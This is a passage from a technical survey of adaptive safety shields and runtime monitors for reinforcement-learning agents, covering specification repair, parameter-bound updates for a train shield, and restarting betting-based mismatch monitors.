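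Raising η from 0 to 0.05 increased the quadrotor's median closest distance to obstacles from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres. On a real quadrotor with a fan blowing on it, the method stayed safe in all eight flights, while a filter with a fixed model violated its limit in six.

The safety proof requires a candidate at least as pessimistic about safety as the real dynamics, a tolerance large enough to keep that candidate, and a command that satisfies all the conditions at every step. AL-Sunni and colleagues could not calculate the necessary tolerance during operation and chose it by experiment. In their hardware tests they set the tolerance η to 0, which does not guarantee that the filter keeps the pessimistic candidate.

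The short window works for changes in wind or load because they affect every step. On the wet ledge, a five-step window contains no slip 17% of the time, and it then fits the dry model perfectly. A window long enough to be informative about rare random events would react slowly, so the betting test is the better choice for them, even though it is slower than the short window. Operators should also watch the smallest prediction error among the candidate models. If even the best candidate predicts poorly, none of them matches the real dynamics.

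### Repairing the specification

Probabilities and parameters can't fix a model that rules out something that happens. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, change the logical specification instead. When the environment violates an assumption, the software pauses the agent and repairs the specification in a loop:

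1. A learning program weakens the violated assumption until it allows what happened. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples.
2. A synthesis program checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If so, it computes the new shield.
3. If not, it produces a counter-strategy, which shows how the environment could force a violation. The learning program weakens a guarantee so that this strategy no longer succeeds, and the check starts again.

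In one test case, a mine pump must run after the water gets high and must be off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action meets both guarantees. The repair drops the assumption and changes the first guarantee to require the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

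The agents trained in conditions where the assumption held, and the deployment tests violated it. Reward is negative because it penalizes pumping, switching and high water. "Guarantees met" refers to the repaired guarantees.

| Controller | Reward in deployment | Guarantees met in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
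| fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| learning agent, shield that steps aside when no action is allowed | −747 | 0% |
| learning agent, repaired shield | −765 | 100% |

The repaired shield met the guarantees with almost no loss of reward compared with the shield that stopped intervening. In this environment, a shield that stops intervening whenever no action satisfies the specification gives no protection when it is needed.

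In a second test, the agent played the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once the level reached 48. The software revised the assumption to allow both rates and dropped the goals of reaching divers at two of the depths, but kept the guarantee that oxygen never runs out. The repaired shield met this guarantee in every test episode, while the original shield almost always failed. The agent's average score was 59 with the shield repaired during the run and 76 with one that engineers had repaired in advance, but the difference is within the noise because the test used only five random seeds.

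The change in Seaquest came just early enough for a repair to work. The submarine rises four units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92, which uses 46 of the 48 remaining units of oxygen. If the faster rate had begun at 40, no repair could have saved a submarine at the bottom. The theorem shows only that a controller can meet the repaired guarantees from the current state, and the repair may have weakened those guarantees. Designers should therefore mark the guarantees that the software may never weaken. If the software can't find a repair that keeps them, it should call a person. In the pump example, keeping the methane rule and relaxing the flooding rule depended on a judgement about which accident is worse.

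The repair can use only variables already in the specification. The Seaquest specification had a variable for faster oxygen loss, and the original assumption was that it was false. The method could not account for a wet floor if the specification had no variable for it. Georgescu and colleagues also note that the method needs discrete states and that the repair loop can be slow for large specifications. However, the method leaves a readable record of every assumption and guarantee it changed, which operators can check before they return control.

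Meng and Kress-Gazit, whose robot detected that an obstacle had moved, also relax the violated assumption. Before giving up any of the task, they look for new robot skills, such as taking a different route, that would make the original task possible again. This protects the guarantees better, but the robot has to be able to learn or carry out the new skill.

### Updating the parameters of a finished proof

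In the method of Feng and colleagues, experts prove a shield safe before deployment for all values of certain unknown quantities. At runtime, the software only updates the bounds on these quantities, so it needs no new proof and no new search. Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point. The driver's command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to slow down by at least

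b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ),

and a train at speed v stops within v²/2b. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards. If b isn't enough for that, the fallback brakes with full force.

Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared, θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1. Then b is 0.5, and a train at 30 metres per second needs 900 metres to stop. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05, b is 0.9 and the stopping distance is 500 metres.

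The method also handles quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of the track. If the slope's effect changes by at most k per metre, a measurement at one point bounds the effect at every other point, though the bound gets weaker with distance. Measurement noise is random, so each bound can fail. The software starts with a total failure budget, such as 10⁻⁶, and subtracts the failure probability of every bound it computes. With a measurement error of 0.1 metres per second squared and a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, one measurement needs a margin of 0.52, and the average of 25 independent measurements at the same place needs 0.10. When the budget runs out, the software stops updating and keeps its existing bounds.

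Spending less of the budget on each bound widens the margins only slightly. At 10⁻⁷ per bound, the budget lasts for ten bounds, and at 10⁻⁸ it lasts for a hundred, with margins only 8% wider. A separate program decides how to spend the budget and how to weight the measurements. This program can be a neural network trained to do this, because its mistakes can make the shield too cautious but can't invalidate the proof.

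The method's main limit is that it can only tighten bounds. Feng and colleagues require this so that new knowledge never makes a state that counted as safe unsafe. That works when the unknown quantity is constant, but a mismatch alarm may mean that it has changed. If the brakes have worn, the bound of 0.95 is wrong and the operators have to return to 0.6. A train 600 metres from its stopping point is then no longer safe. The operators can brake at once, which may not be enough, or they can keep the shield from ever relying fully on the tighter bounds. For example, the shield could plan with a bound halfway between the original and the learned one, but journeys would be slower.

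The proof also assumes that the model has a fixed form. If the train's response to the command isn't a straight line, no values of θ and φ are right, so the software needs to monitor whether the form is wrong. A new lower bound on θ that exceeds an old upper bound would be one sign of this.

### Restarting the monitor and returning control

The new shield needs a monitor that tests the new model. The monitor's wealth starts at 1, because the old wealth was evidence against the old model. It should bet only on steps the builders didn't use to estimate the new model, because a model tends to fit the data it was estimated from better than it fits new data. The earlier data can still help to choose the bets.

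Repeated restarts add up. If each of ten monitors has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is up to 40%. To keep the total at α however often the builders restart, they can give monitor number j the level

α(j) = α / (j × (j + 1)).

These levels add up to α. With α = 0.05, the first monitor has a level of 0.025 and raises an alarm at a wealth of 40. The second has 0.0083 and raises one at 120, and the tenth at 2,200. For a mismatch as large as the one on the wet ledge, the interval monitor takes about 51, 67 and 107 steps to raise an alarm at these three levels, compared with 42 at the full 5%. The builders have to plan this from the start, because a first monitor with α = 0.05 leaves no false-alarm probability for later ones.

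Rationing α across the monitors is worthwhile if false alarms are very disruptive. Otherwise every monitor can keep α = 0.05. If each rebuilt model is right, the expected number of false alarms after a genuine change is at most 0.05/0.95, or about one for every 19 changes.

The rebuilt interval can also miss the true value, with probability δ, and the monitor may then raise an alarm even though nothing has changed since the rebuild. To limit needless alarms of both kinds, the builders have to keep the sum of α and δ over all rebuilds within a fixed limit. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 makes a Hoeffding interval 27% wider.

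The interval's width also determines what the new monitor can detect. If the ledge dries and p returns to 0.1, that value is still at the edge of the interval from 0.10 to 0.52, so the monitor never raises an alarm and the robot takes the detour indefinitely. With the interval from 0.25 to 0.35, which took 740 steps to estimate, a monitor that bets on too few slips multiplies its wealth by 1.2 after a firm step and by 0.4 after a slip. As the second monitor in the sequence, it would detect the drier floor after about 66 steps. This alarm doesn't reopen the ledge, but it signals that operators should start the test for switching back, which takes about 170 more steps.

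Operators should also expect the agent to perform worse for a while after it takes over. Brorholt and colleagues found that rewards dropped in several environments when the first updated shield took effect, because the agent had learned under different restrictions. The robot has learned to cross the ledge, and the new shield will block it each time it tries. It can relearn its routes on the floor, where the monitor also gets its evidence.
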